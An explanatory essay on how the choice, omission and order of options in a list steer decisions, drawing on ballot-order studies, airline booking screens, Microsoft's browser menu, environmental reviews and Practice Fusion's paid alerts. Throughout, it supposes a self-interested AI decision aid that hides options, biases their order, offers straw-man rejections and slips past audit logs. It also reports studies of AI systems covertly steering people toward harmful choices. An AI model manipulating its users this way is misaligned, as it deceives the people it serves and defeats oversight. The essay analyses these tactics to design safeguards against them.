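General training against overconfidence had a limited effect. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. They gave odds above 50 to 1 for more than half of their answers, and were often wrong even at far higher odds. The researchers then gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on probability and on matching confidence to accuracy. This group still gave odds of 50 to 1 or more for about a third of its answers, and only 83% of those answers were correct, when at least 98% should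 have been.

Gehlbach and colleagues propose that people write down their remaining questions before they judge, but they didn't test this. Asked whether they still had questions about important details, people in their data gave ratings near the middle of the scale whether they had read half the arguments or all of them. This is one reason to doubt the proposal, since people who had read only half didn't seem to have more questions.

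### Checklists and the trouble with a short one

A checklist can help the decider notice what is missing. In *Risk*, a guide he wrote for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff lists as a psychological principle that people can't readily detect omissions in the evidence they receive. He advises reporters covering environmental stories to use a protocol like those scientists use in their own work. A checklist won't supply knowledge that its users lack, he writes, but it helps them use all they know "and acknowledge what they leave out".

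One of the protocols he recommends is the fault tree, which gave his own students and mechanics false reassurance when he removed half of it. Both results are believable. A full tree reminds people of causes they would have forgotten, but they worry too little about the causes missing from a pruned one.

The same goes for the standing form with headings for road, air, sea and negotiation. If it has no heading for sheltering in place until the fighting moves on, the fault-tree results suggest that people will give that option less thought than it merits, even with a line for "other" at the bottom. It therefore matters who writes the headings, because a self-interested aid that drafts its own form can leave out the boats there as well as in its list of options.

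Fischhoff describes another protocol that avoids some of this. Engineers draw flow diagrams that account for all of a material, because whatever goes into a process must come out somewhere. Using this approach, Harriss and Hohenemser concluded in 1978 that pollution controls had not reduced the total mercury released into the environment. The controls had only replaced a few large polluters with many small ones. If something is missing from the diagram, the totals don't balance, so engineers can detect a gap without first thinking of the missing item.

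A commander can't tell from a briefing alone how many options were left out, but she can if the system has to log every option it generates. If the log has eleven options and the briefing has three, she knows that eight are missing, even if she hasn't thought of any of them, and can ask to see them. This catches an aid that generates a sea route and then drops it, but not one that never generates the sea route or has learned to keep unwelcome options out of the log.

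### Aids that steer on purpose

In all of these experiments, people decided what to leave out. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used a machine to steer choices instead. They first trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in simple games, then trained a second system against that imitation until it learned to push choices toward a target.

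In one game, people repeatedly picked one of two options and sometimes won a reward. The system decided when each option would give a reward, but it had to make the same number of rewards available on both. People picked the option the system was steering them toward about 70% of the time, when one would expect a roughly even split. In another game, people had to respond to some symbols but not others, and the system led them to make more mistakes.

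Both options were on the screen in every round, and the system never described either of them in words. An inspector who checked that the list was complete, or who added up the rewards, would have found nothing wrong. The system steered players by timing the rewards, based on each player's earlier choices. This experiment is the closest one here to the capable aid, because the system had a goal, a model of the decider and a fairness rule that it obeyed while defeating its purpose.

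It also needed many quick rounds. An evacuation happens once, so an aid has little chance to learn from the commander's reactions. But a system that briefs the same commander every morning for a year has plenty of rounds.

Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested something closer to ordinary advice. 233 people talked with a chat assistant about financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. One version of the assistant tried to serve the user, another had a hidden goal, and a third had a hidden goal and a set of explicit psychological tactics.

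Among people making financial decisions, about 62% of those who talked with the second version shifted toward a harmful option, compared with 36% of those who talked with the neutral one. For emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The hidden goal thus added about 26 percentage points for financial decisions and nearly 30 for emotional ones. These estimates are rough because each version had fewer than 80 users. Many people making financial decisions shifted toward a harmful option even without being steered.

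Giving the assistant explicit tactics made no visible difference. With them, it swayed about 60% of people in the financial decisions and 42% in the emotional ones. A rule that banned a list of manipulative techniques would miss much of the problem, because a model given only a goal found its own way to pursue it.

The participants had rated their options before the conversation, but many changed their minds anyway. Part of Talbert's proposal is that analysts record their view before they see the machine's confidence score, and this result counts against relying on that step alone. The record does let someone else see later that an analyst's view has changed, and in which direction.

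### From online volunteers to commanders and physicians

Most of these people were students or online volunteers who spent a few minutes on decisions that didn't matter to them, such as one about an invented school that might run out of water. They also couldn't ask anyone for help, which is the first thing a professional would do. A commander can send an officer to look at the harbor, and a physician can call a colleague. The volunteers in Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment rated their curiosity about a second article at about 70 out of 100, so many of them would have read more if they could.

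The mechanics, who did better than the students, are the best evidence here about professionals. An experienced physician reading a machine's list of five possible diagnoses may resemble them, since she has seen many of the missing ones before. But 29 mechanics filling in a form can't show how often a physician would think of a diagnosis missing from the list, and the experiments didn't measure the effect of fatigue or rank. The experiments show more clearly which way an omission pushes people, and that it can do so without a deadline or a deceptive sentence.

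Evidence from outside the laboratory is more realistic but harder to interpret. Combs and Slovic counted the deaths that two American newspapers on opposite coasts reported in alternate months over a year. Diabetes killed about twice as many Americans as homicide did, but the papers reported 278 and 208 deaths from homicide and only one from diabetes between them. People asked to estimate the national totals gave a figure for homicide nearly four times their figure for diabetes. Across 41 causes of death, people's estimates closely followed the newspapers' coverage, even after the researchers adjusted for the true frequencies. But Slovic and colleagues point out that readers could be influencing the newspapers, because editors may print what readers already care about.

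Slovic and colleagues also collected real cases in which experts overlooked a way that a system could fail. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, which were supposed to be independent, because their cables ran close together. These cases show that skilled people with time and a great deal at stake can leave out important branches, but not how often they do, since nobody collects the analyses that turned out to be complete.

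Professionals may also learn less from experience about omitted options than about listed ones. Receivers in the disclosure game could learn to distrust silence if they found out after each round what the sender had withheld. A commander who evacuates a town by the north road learns how the evacuation went, and a physician learns how her patient did on the drug she prescribed, but neither normally finds out about an option that was left off the list.

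## Ballots and surveys: order effects and rotation

People rarely find out what a list left out, but researchers can measure how its order affects choices, and elections are the best place to do so. In an election, thousands of people choose from the same short list on one day, the result matters, and officials publish the votes by area. If a candidate does better in areas where her name comes first, and nothing else differs, the difference is an order effect, meaning that position alone changed what people chose.

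Candidates listed first usually differ from the others in more than position. Until 1975 California put incumbents at the top of most statewide ballots, and incumbents tend to win anyway. Alphabetical order has a less obvious flaw, which Miller and Krosnick (1998) describe in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*. People tend to like names that share their own initial, and more surnames begin with a letter from the first half of the alphabet (655 pages of the Columbus, Ohio phone book, against 374 for the second half). A candidate named Adams may therefore beat one named Young for reasons unrelated to their positions on the ballot.

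A lottery solves this problem because a random order doesn't favor incumbents or candidates with popular initials. Rotation goes further by putting each candidate first in some areas and lower down in others, so researchers can compare the same candidate's results in different positions. Officials adopt these rules for fairness, but the rules also create natural experiments in real elections.

### California's alphabet lottery

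California began setting ballot order by lottery after its supreme court struck down the rule that listed incumbents first. Officials seal each letter of the alphabet in an identical opaque capsule, shake the container "vigorously", as the law requires, and draw the letters one at a time. The drawn order applies to every letter in a name, so Campbell comes before Carlson only if M was drawn before R. For statewide offices, this sets the order in the first of 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the top name from the previous district moves to the bottom.

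Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the lottery to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. The table gives the average gain from being listed first, compared with all other positions, in percentage points of the vote. The figures for primaries are shares of the party's own vote.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
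|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In general elections, being listed first had no measurable effect on the vote for Democrats and Republicans. It gained minor-party candidates a fraction of a percentage point, which is a lot for someone who gets 1% of the vote. In primaries, it helped nearly every candidate. Ho and Imai attribute this to the effort of reading the ballot, since voters work down the list and stop when the next name no longer seems worth considering. In a general election, most voters learn what they need from the party label, but in a primary every candidate has the same label. Ho and Imai count 7 primaries out of 59 in which the runner-up might have won if listed first, although one of their captions gives the number as 4.

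A famous result from the same lottery is probably wrong. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy had reported that in 2000 George W. Bush did 9.5 points better in California districts where his name came first than in those where it came last. Seven candidates shared the 80 districts, so each was first in only 11 or 12, and a single draw had fixed the whole sequence. Ho and Imai found that the districts where Bush happened to be first also had more registered Republicans. Across districts grouped by his ballot position, Republican registration fell from first place to last in almost the same pattern as his vote. Ballot order can't have affected registration, because registration came before the election. When they compared first place with all other places, not just the last, Bush's gain shrank to about one point, well within the range of chance. They also note that testing seven candidates separately,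 each at the 10% significance level, gives about a 52% chance of finding at least one effect by luck if the tests are independent.

A trial of a decision aid could have the same problem if it drew one order of the options and then rotated it through a fixed sequence of units. Drawing a new order for every briefing would avoid this.

### One order for every voter

In California's city council and school board elections, a lottery sets the order of candidates and the order is not rotated, so the same candidate is listed first on every ballot in a race. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, studied 7,846 local races from 1995 to 2008. A candidate in a random position would have won 50.3% of the time, because many of the races filled two or three seats. Candidates listed first won 55.1% of the time, which is 4.8 percentage points more often,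 and a statistical model put the advantage at 4.4 points. About one in ten of the first-listed candidates who would otherwise have lost won because of their position.

The gain in votes was smaller, averaging about 2.3 points in races with three or more candidates, but a small shift can decide a close race. Most of the first candidate's extra wins came at the expense of candidates in the middle of the list. In the 523 races with five candidates for two seats, for example, each position would have produced about 209 winners if order had no effect, but the first produced 247 and the fourth only 174.

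Candidates who won after being listed first on the ballot were also more likely to lose the next election. Meredith and Salant consider this consistent with ballot position having helped weaker candidates win. If so, an order effect can make the choice worse as well as arbitrary.

The usual explanation for these order effects is satisficing, which means taking the first option that seems good enough. Meredith and Salant tested this using races for two or three seats. A satisficing voter who knows how many votes she has will always have one left when she reaches the second name, so the first two candidates listed should do equally well. But candidates listed second won about 7 points less often than those listed first. Some voters may not have known they had several votes, but Meredith and Salant conclude that this kind of satisficing can't fully explain the pattern. Getting a commander to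 read past the first acceptable option might therefore not remove the effect.

### New York and Ohio

New York City rotates names by precinct in its primaries, and in 1998 its 5,616 precincts had only about 80 voters each. With that many precincts instead of 80 districts, the accident behind the Bush result is much less likely. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, examined the 1998 Democratic primary and found that candidates did better when listed first than in any other position in 71 of 79 contests. Being listed first added about 2 points in the four statewide contests and a median of 3.6 points in the local ones. The local effects varied widely, and only 17 of 75 were statistically significant.

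In seven contests, the advantage of being listed first was larger than the winner's margin. In one of them, a race for a seat in Congress, Anthony Weiner beat Melinda Katz by fewer than 500 votes out of 45,113. Katz led 3,575 to 3,282 where she was listed first, and Weiner led 3,729 to 3,110 where he was. Koppell and Steen think Katz would probably have won the seat if she had been listed first in every precinct.

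Miller and Krosnick studied 118 races in Ohio's three largest counties in 1992. They found significant order effects in 48% of the races, and 89% of the significant effects favored candidates near the top. On average, these effects gave candidates 2.33 percentage points more when they were listed first than when they were listed last. Four of the races would have had a different winner under at least one fixed order. Bill Clinton and the elder George Bush, whom every voter had heard of, did not gain significantly from being listed first in any of the three counties.

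### A null result and the conditions that matter

Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, looked for ballot order effects in eight statewide races in California's 1998 general election and mostly didn't find them. They compared census tracts, adjusting for party registration, ideology and other differences, and tested last place as well as first. Last place helped candidates as often as first place did, and both hurt candidates more often than they helped. In the race for lieutenant governor, the Democrat gained an estimated 2.6 points from being listed first and 2.2 from being listed last.

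This contradicts the other studies less than it seems to. The races were all partisan contests in a general election, where Ho and Imai also found no gains for major-party candidates. The two teams disagree about minor-party candidates, for whom Ho and Imai found small but consistent gains. All the tracts in a district had the same ballot order, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Some of the effects in both directions may therefore be noise.

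Several of these researchers were connected to lawsuits over ballot order. Koppell and Steen began their project to support a plaintiff who was the father of one and the father-in-law of the other. Alvarez and Hasen were experts for the city of Compton, California, where a losing mayor had argued that the clerk used the wrong alphabet. The trial judge relied on one study and its coauthor's testimony to move votes from the winner to the loser, which reversed the election, but an appeals court overruled him. Alvarez and colleagues reasonably object to this use of the research. An average over many races can justify a rule about ballots, but it can't establish who would have won in Compton. Similarly, an inquiry couldn't use an average to determine whether our commander chose the north road because it was at the top.

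The studies suggest that order matters most when people know little about the options. In Ohio, the effect was larger in races that newspapers had barely covered and in races without party labels on the ballot. In New York, it rose from about 2 points for statewide offices to almost 4 for obscure party posts. The effect also tends to grow with the number of names. In Meredith and Salant's study, candidates listed first won 53% of races with two candidates for one seat and 61% of races with six candidates for three seats; chance alone would give 50% in both cases. Miller and Krosnick found that order had less effect toward the end of a long ballot, although they had expected tired voters to rely on it more.

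A commander who has driven both roads can rely on what she knows, much as a voter can rely on party labels. If the aid gives her six unfamiliar plans that all look sound, she is more like a voter in a primary, where party labels don't help, and the plan listed first probably has an advantage. The size of that advantage is a guess, because voters spend only a few seconds on some of these contests, while lives depend on her choice.

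### Lists people read and lists they hear

Order effects also appear in surveys and laboratory tasks, where the direction depends on whether people see the options or hear them. Miller and Krosnick cite dozens of experiments in which people who saw the options favored the early ones. Students answer multiple-choice questions correctly more often if the right answer comes first. In one experiment, people guessed the answers to questions that the experimenter had only imagined, and they tended to pick the first answers listed. But when someone reads the options aloud, people overwhelmingly favor the last one.

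For written lists, Miller and Krosnick suggest that people look mainly for reasons to choose an option, and think less about each one as they tire and their short-term memory fills up. If they can think only of reasons against the options, the same process should favor the last option rather than the first. Koppell and Steen attribute the difference between reading and hearing to which option is easiest to reach, which is the first on paper and the last in a telephone interview. A self-interested aid would therefore put the north road at the top of a written briefing and at the end of one that an officer reads over the radio.

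Pollsters usually deal with order effects by giving different respondents different orders, so that no one option gets all the advantage of being listed first. But careless answers stay in the data and pull the result toward a tie. Suppose 100 people rank policies A, B and C, and 30 of them just write 1, 2, 3 down the page. Of the 70 who think about it, 42 put A first, 21 put B first and 7 put C first. If the order varies evenly, the careless people add 10 first-place votes to each policy, for totals of 52, 31 and 17. A still wins, but by 21 votes instead of the 30 it would have won by if everyone had thought about it and split the same way.

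### The arithmetic of a 6-point bonus

Suppose 100 commanders face the evacuation, each with the same list of options in the order A, B, C. Six of them take whichever option is listed first. The other 94 choose on the merits, with 30 choosing A (the north road), 33 choosing B (the south road) and 31 choosing C (the airlift).

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first for everyone | 36 | 33 | 31 |
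| B first for everyone | 30 | 39 | 31 |
| C first for everyone | 30 | 33 | 37 |
| Rotation, average | 32 | 35 | 33 |

If the order is fixed, the option listed first wins. Under rotation, each option is listed first for a third of the commanders, so each gets a third of the 6-point bonus, or 2 points. Because every option gets the same bonus, B wins, as it would if order had no effect.

In practice the bonuses may not cancel exactly. Meredith and Salant found that in local races with five or more candidates, being listed first gave strong candidates about 4.4 extra points and weak ones 2.5. Rotation would therefore slightly favor options people already liked, which is a fairly harmless error.

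Our commander sees only one order. If the software shuffles the list and C lands on top, C gets all 6 points of extra probability, with no other lists to offset them. Shuffling still prevents the aid from determining which option gets the bonus. If the aid is steering her toward A, shuffling cuts A's expected gain from position from 6 points to 2, the same as B's and C's. But the chance that she picks an option because it was at the top is still 6 in 100. A flawed aid may already have been ordering the list more or less arbitrarily, in which case shuffling barely helps her.

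She could get some of the benefit of rotation by giving the list to three staff officers in three different orders and asking each to choose before they talk. Three answers are too few to average out the effect of order, but if each officer picks the option at the top of his own list, order may be influencing their choices. If she doesn't have three people and a few minutes for this, she should still be able to shuffle the list.

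### Shuffling an aid's list

Election practice suggests drawing the order of an aid's options only after the aid has finished writing them. California draws its alphabet only after candidates have filed, so that nobody can plan around the result. An aid that knew C would come first could open C's paragraph with the risks. Even without knowing the order, it could show the commander which option was meant to be the main one by writing "if the north road fails" into the description of C.

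The draw also has to be outside the aid's control. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials, recommends a mechanical device such as a bingo cage because onlookers can watch it work, unlike a computer program. A mechanical device is probably impractical in a command post, but a separate program could make each draw and log it, so that an auditor can later check whether each option came first about equally often.

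Such a check is worth making because a randomized order can still favor some options, as the faulty shuffle of Microsoft's browser menu in Europe did. One method in the guide randomly draws only a starting letter, then lists the candidates alphabetically from there. With the guide's sample candidates, Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams, Tawa would come first for eight starting letters (M to T) and Williams for only three (U to W). North Carolina, which uses this method, also randomizes whether the alphabet runs forward or backward. Averaged over both directions, Tawa comes first for 5.5 of the 26 letters and Williams for 4.5, close to the equal share of 5.2.

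The guide is less reliable on the size of the effect. It presents the 10-point Bush result as the largest on record without mentioning that Ho and Imai, whom it cites on the same page, had explained it away 17 years earlier. It also reports that the advantage of being listed first exceeded the winning margin in New York, without adding that this was true in only 7 of 79 contests.

Rotation makes elections more expensive because officials have to print more versions of the ballot. It also makes counting more prone to error, and Koppell and Steen note that it becomes almost impossible to send each voter an accurate sample. Software avoids most of these problems, and Koppell and Steen expected electronic voting machines to make it easy to vary the order from one voter to the next. But even with software, when members of a staff see different orders, "option two" no longer means the same thing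 to everyone. Fixed names such as "north road" would prevent this confusion better than letters would, because the letter A suggests first place.

Shuffling the options doesn't restore the missing sea route, and A keeps its recommendation and long paragraph wherever it lands. Shuffling also destroys any useful information in the order. If an aid has produced 300 courses of action, the commander needs the ranking to find the good ones. Even with five options, she may want the fastest first. She can then choose the measure herself and have the list sorted by it. Like shuffling, this prevents the aid from controlling the order, provided that someone other than the aid supplies the travel times.

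## Four cases of options displayed by an interested party

Officials who draw ballot orders usually gain nothing from the result, but many other lists of options come from someone who stands to gain from the choice. Four such cases have long public records: travel agents' booking screens, the browser menu in European copies of Windows, the alternatives in US environmental reviews, and prescribing alerts in American doctors' software.

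### Airline reservation screens

In 1976 American Airlines began placing terminals for Sabre, its reservation system, in travel agencies. United and other airlines followed with their own systems. The terminals also listed rival airlines, because agents had little use for a system that showed only one airline's flights. By the mid-1980s, 43% of US travel agencies (by revenue) used American's system and 27% used United's, according to the federal appeals ruling in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (Seventh Circuit, 1985). Few agencies had a second system, so most agents saw every airline's flights in an order that one airline had chosen.

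The court gave a hypothetical example of how an owner could use this. Frontier has a nonstop flight from Denver to New York at noon, United has an identical one at 12:25, and a customer wants to leave around noon. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, so it ranks Frontier's as if it left at 12:30 and lists United's first. The screen still showed the true departure times, and the court thought a moderately alert agent would see through the trick. But the screen had room for only eight flights, so a few such penalties could push a more convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent had to press a button to see.

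American Airlines found in a 1982 study that agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time. These figures overstate the effect of position. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) points out that the top flight is often the one that suits the customer best, although position also brings bookings by itself, much as it brings votes on a ballot. According to Edelman's *Distribution at American Airlines (A)* (2009), American reported that the first 200 agencies to install its terminals brought in an extra $20.1 million a year from passengers, a 500% return on its investment. Some of that money presumably came from easier booking rather than from the ranking.

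The bias came to light because the people it hurt, travel agents and airlines without systems of their own, could see it and complained to Congress. In 1982 Congress asked the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the airline regulator, and the Justice Department to investigate. In 1984 the Board banned airline-owned systems from using an airline's identity to rank or select flights. It had concluded that agents and their customers could not prevent or offset biased displays.

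The Board also stopped United from omitting some competitors' flights. Some pairs of airlines listed their connecting flights under the larger partner's name alone. United called this deceptive and announced that it would delete such connections from its system, which would have hidden them from its agents. The Board forbade the deletions and kept for itself the job of protecting passengers from deception.

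The owners soon found ways around the rules. The ban covered only each system's principal display, so some owners added biased secondary displays. The Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, later got them to agree to stop, and banned the practice in 1992. Some owners also limited how many connecting airports other airlines could have the systems search.

Neutral-looking criteria were harder to ban. United's system, Apollo, ranked connections on a single airline, which most travelers prefer, above connections between two. It counted a commuter airline that flew turboprops to Denver under United's code as United. For passengers changing to a United flight at Denver, Apollo therefore listed those turboprops above the jets that Frontier, a separate airline, flew in the same markets. Frontier complained that many agents never learned of its service.

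Apollo also gave heavy weight to how close a flight's departure was to the time the traveler had asked for. This put some inconvenient connections above one-stop flights with no change of plane. The weighting helped United and US Airways, Apollo's main U.S. owners, which ran connecting flights through hubs, and hurt Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express, which didn't. American asked the department to make other systems rely less on total travel time. According to its internal documents, this criterion tended to push American's own flights down the list.

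The trucking company's decision aid could do the same in the evacuation. If a rule forbids it from putting the company's trucks first, it can rank courses of action by how soon the first vehicle can leave. That is a sensible measure when 400 people have to be out by nightfall, and both roads will probably rank above the boats.

It is still unclear how much the ban reduced the owners' gains. Rezendes (1988), in *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, gave Congress two sets of estimates of the extra revenue an airline earned by owning a system. The owners estimated 9 to 24% before the ban and 9 to 15% afterward, while the department estimated 12 to 40% afterward. The department attributed the remaining gain to a "halo effect", meaning the good business relationship between an airline and the agencies it supplied. That may be right, but a disguised ranking would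 also increase bookings, so revenue figures can't separate the two.

Rezendes worked for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. United claimed that its extra revenue ended with the ban, while consultants for 11 rival airlines assumed in their estimate that half of it continued. In *Airline Competition* (1986), GAO concluded that both sides had made arbitrary adjustments to figures from before the ban. In 1992 GAO reported that agents might still find it easier and more reliable to book the airline whose internal reservation system shared the computer, because of differences that were hard to observe. The operators of the two largest systems said that the effect on bookings was minimal and that they were removing the differences anyway.

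In 1997 the department banned two more forms of bias. Each system had to offer at least one display that didn't favor single-airline connections. Every display also had to either give real weight to travel time in selecting flights or rank single-plane flights above connections. The department postponed a broader rule requiring every ranking to be rationally related to what consumers wanted. It had worried earlier about second-guessing the systems' choices, and doubted that there was a single best way to list flights. Agencies could rearrange the display with other companies' software, but relatively few did, which is discouraging for any safeguard that a busy commander has to switch on herself.

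By 2004 the US airlines had sold their reservation systems and were selling more tickets on their own websites, so the Department of Transportation let its ban on biased displays expire. But it kept the ban for six more months because systems "might well be expected to bias their displays" without one, according to its *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004). A system with no airline owner could still sell an airline a better position in the display. In 2016 the department brought back a narrower ban, which covers only bias that sellers don't disclose.

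### Microsoft's browser menu in Europe

The European Commission objected in 2009 that Microsoft gave its browser, Internet Explorer, an unfair advantage by building it into Windows. Microsoft promised to show European users a menu of competing browsers for five years, and the Commission made the promise legally binding. Microsoft therefore had to build and maintain a menu that could only draw users away from Internet Explorer. The top five browsers were supposed to appear in random order.

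The Slovak technology site DSL.sk tested Microsoft's browser choice menu soon after its launch in 2010 and found that the order of the browsers was far from random (Weir, 2010). Rob Weir, a software architect at IBM, then ran Microsoft's code 10,000 times. Internet Explorer appeared in fifth and last place half the time, IT World Canada reports, while Chrome appeared in the first three places more often than any other browser. Firefox came first less often than Opera, which had about a tenth as many users.

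Some bloggers suspected that Microsoft had rigged the menu because it knew people favored the browser on the far right. Weir blamed a "rookie mistake in the code", according to IT Pro's *Expert questions randomness of browser ballot*. The code used a sorting routine that compared the browsers in pairs and gave each comparison a random result, which does not shuffle them fairly.

Suppose a program sorts A, B and C by adding one letter at a time. It flips a coin to order A and B, then flips again to decide whether C goes after the last of them. If so, C stays at the end and the program stops. C therefore ends up last half the time instead of a third of the time. A correct shuffle fills the places one by one, each time drawing from all the remaining letters.

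Microsoft replaced the code within about a week of the reports, according to CodeGuru's *Microsoft changes European IE browser ballot shuffling algorithm* (2010). Most of the evidence on written lists suggests that last place would have hurt Internet Explorer, so the flaw looks like a mistake rather than an attempt by Microsoft to favor its own browser. Outsiders could catch the flaw quickly because the menu was on a public website, where anyone could run the code as often as they liked.

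Microsoft's other failure was to leave the menu out of an updated version of Windows 7 from May 2011 to July 2012, so about 15 million users in the EU didn't see it. Microsoft called this a technical error and said it had believed the menu was in place when it filed its compliance report in December 2011. In March 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. Users who never got the menu couldn't discover the problem by reloading the page, as they could with the lopsided order.

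Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to offer similar menus on phones. Several small browser companies reported sharp increases in new users soon afterward, but these are their own figures and the increases are from a small base. Safari and Chrome still dominate. Apple designed its own menu, as Microsoft had. It changed the design after the Commission opened an investigation, which the Commission closed in April 2025.

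### Rejected alternatives in environmental review

US environmental law provides the fullest trial of displaying rejected options. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the effects of a major project, and the alternatives to it, before going ahead or issuing a permit. From 1978, White House rules also required agencies to explore all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. If an agency eliminated an alternative without studying it in detail, it had to briefly explain why.

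The agency drew up this list itself, and it often wanted the project or was reviewing an application from someone who did. A short list of weak alternatives made the project easier to approve and defend. If opponents noticed that an alternative was missing, they could comment on the draft, and the agency had to respond. If that failed, they could sue.

But an agency could narrow the choice before it listed any options, because it wrote the statement of the project's purpose and didn't have to treat an option that failed to serve that purpose as a reasonable alternative. In *Simmons v. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek and build a reservoir to supply both the city and a neighboring water district. The Corps, which had to approve the dam, defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source. Two smaller sources might have supplied enough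 water, but the definition excluded them before anyone compared their costs or their effects on the creek.

Opponents sued, and the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that had upheld the ban on airline display bias, ruled that the Corps had broken the law by never asking whether a single source was necessary. It warned that an agency could contrive "a purpose so slender" that every competing alternative dropped out. A court in Washington was more lenient in *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991). It let the Federal Aviation Administration study only two options in detail for a cargo hub at Toledo's airport: approving the expansion or not approving it.

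In the evacuation, the aid could define the task as "move 400 people by road or air before nightfall". It could then list every option it had rejected, with honest reasons, and the list would still not include the sea route. A log of every option it had generated might not help either, because an aid that starts from this definition may never generate a sea route. But the definition is a single sentence, so the commander can read it in five seconds and ask why it says "by road or air".

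The rejected options an aid shows can also be straw men. The aid might report that it considered leaving by rowing boat, walking out across a minefield, and waiting until tomorrow, and give a true and damning reason against each. This could be worse than showing no rejected options. In the fault-tree experiments, people rated a diagram with half its branches missing as nearly complete, and a list of rejected options would make an incomplete set look even more thorough. Listing the rowing boat would especially help an aid hide the ferry, because it suggests that the aid has already considered going by sea.

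The White House rules didn't prevent this, because the agency chose which eliminated alternatives to mention and wrote the reasons for eliminating them. Public comment provided some protection by letting outsiders name an alternative and demand an answer. A commander could add similar protection by having a staff officer name two or three courses of action that the aid must either include or reject with a reason. The officer doesn't have to plan them and can just ask, "What about boats?"

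The reason for dropping an option also has to be specific enough to check. The commander can check "the pier is out of service" with one phone call, but "not operationally suitable" gives her nothing to check. If the aid is flawed, a checkable reason may be all the protection she needs. The aid in the evacuation dropped the sea route because its harbor data predated a repair, and anyone who knew about the repair would spot the mistake as soon as they saw the reason.

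A self-interested decision aid can choose which rejected options to show to suit its own interests, so showing them helps much less unless someone else nominates some of them. Even when the officer asks about boats, a capable aid could respond with a reason that is true, discouraging and slow to verify, such as a forecast of heavy seas after dark.

The full American environmental review would be too slow for an emergency. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the rules, found that environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. But much of that time went into studying effects in detail, which listing rejected options doesn't require. Five rejected options with one-line reasons take perhaps a minute to read. A decision-maker under pressure will probably skip the list unless it is short and on the same page as the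 recommendation.

The legal requirement has since weakened. In 2023 Congress wrote into the statute that agencies must study a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that meet the project's purpose. It also let project sponsors prepare the review under the agency's supervision, so a company that wants to build a dam can now draft the list of alternatives to it. In 2025 the council withdrew its rules, including the requirement to list eliminated alternatives and explain why they were rejected. Each agency now sets its own procedures. In May of that year the Supreme Court, in a case about a railway in Utah, told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how broad and detailed their reviews should be. Agencies still have to consider alternatives, but a court is now less likely to intervene as the Seventh Circuit did in *Simmons*.

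### Practice Fusion's prescribing alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software that doctors used to keep patient records. It offered the software for free and relied on drug advertising for revenue, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020). It also sold drug companies sponsorship of the software's alerts, which appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient. The criminal case centered on an alert about pain, which opened a menu of treatments that included opioids.

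Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for this alert, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The opioid maker's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. Practice Fusion had advertised it as a good investment because doctors would prescribe more opioids. The settlement papers called the opioid maker only "Pharma Co. X", as Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes, but Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included these payments.

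The department alleged that Practice Fusion let drug companies choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared and sometimes draft its wording. A sponsor could therefore influence which treatments the doctor saw, which patients triggered the list and how the list described the problem. According to the criminal charge, the pain alerts were inconsistent with guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The civil settlement covered 13 other sponsored alerts. The claims it settled remain allegations, except for what Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case.

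The department says doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but this doesn't show how many they would have written without them. Both companies expected the alert to work, and one paid for it. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to compare similar patients whose doctors did and didn't see it.

Federal investigators exposed the scheme, and the department's account mentions no doctor who noticed it. This isn't surprising, because a doctor had no way to see who had paid for an alert, whereas a travel agent could compare the departure times on the screen. A doctor could have checked the alert against the official guidelines, but one reason to have the software is to save doctors this work.

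Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in January 2020. It also had to publish documents about the scheme and hire an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The approval requirement is stricter than the rules in the other three cases because an outsider can block the content in advance. But it applied only to Practice Fusion, which had to pay the reviewer. Other companies remained subject to the kickback law, which had not deterred Practice Fusion, and some of their software was also subject to the Food and Drug Administration's rules on medical devices.

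### When the rule-breaker files the report

In three of the cases, regulators relied partly on what the regulated party told them. Microsoft reported on its own menu, and federal agencies decided which alternatives deserved study. In a separate part of the Practice Fusion case, the government alleged that the company had deceived the body that certified its software. Doctors needed certified software to collect some federal payments, and to be certified, the software had to let them export summaries of all their patients' records. The Justice Department says that Practice Fusion claimed to meet this requirement when several versions of its software didn't, and that it disabled the feature after certification.

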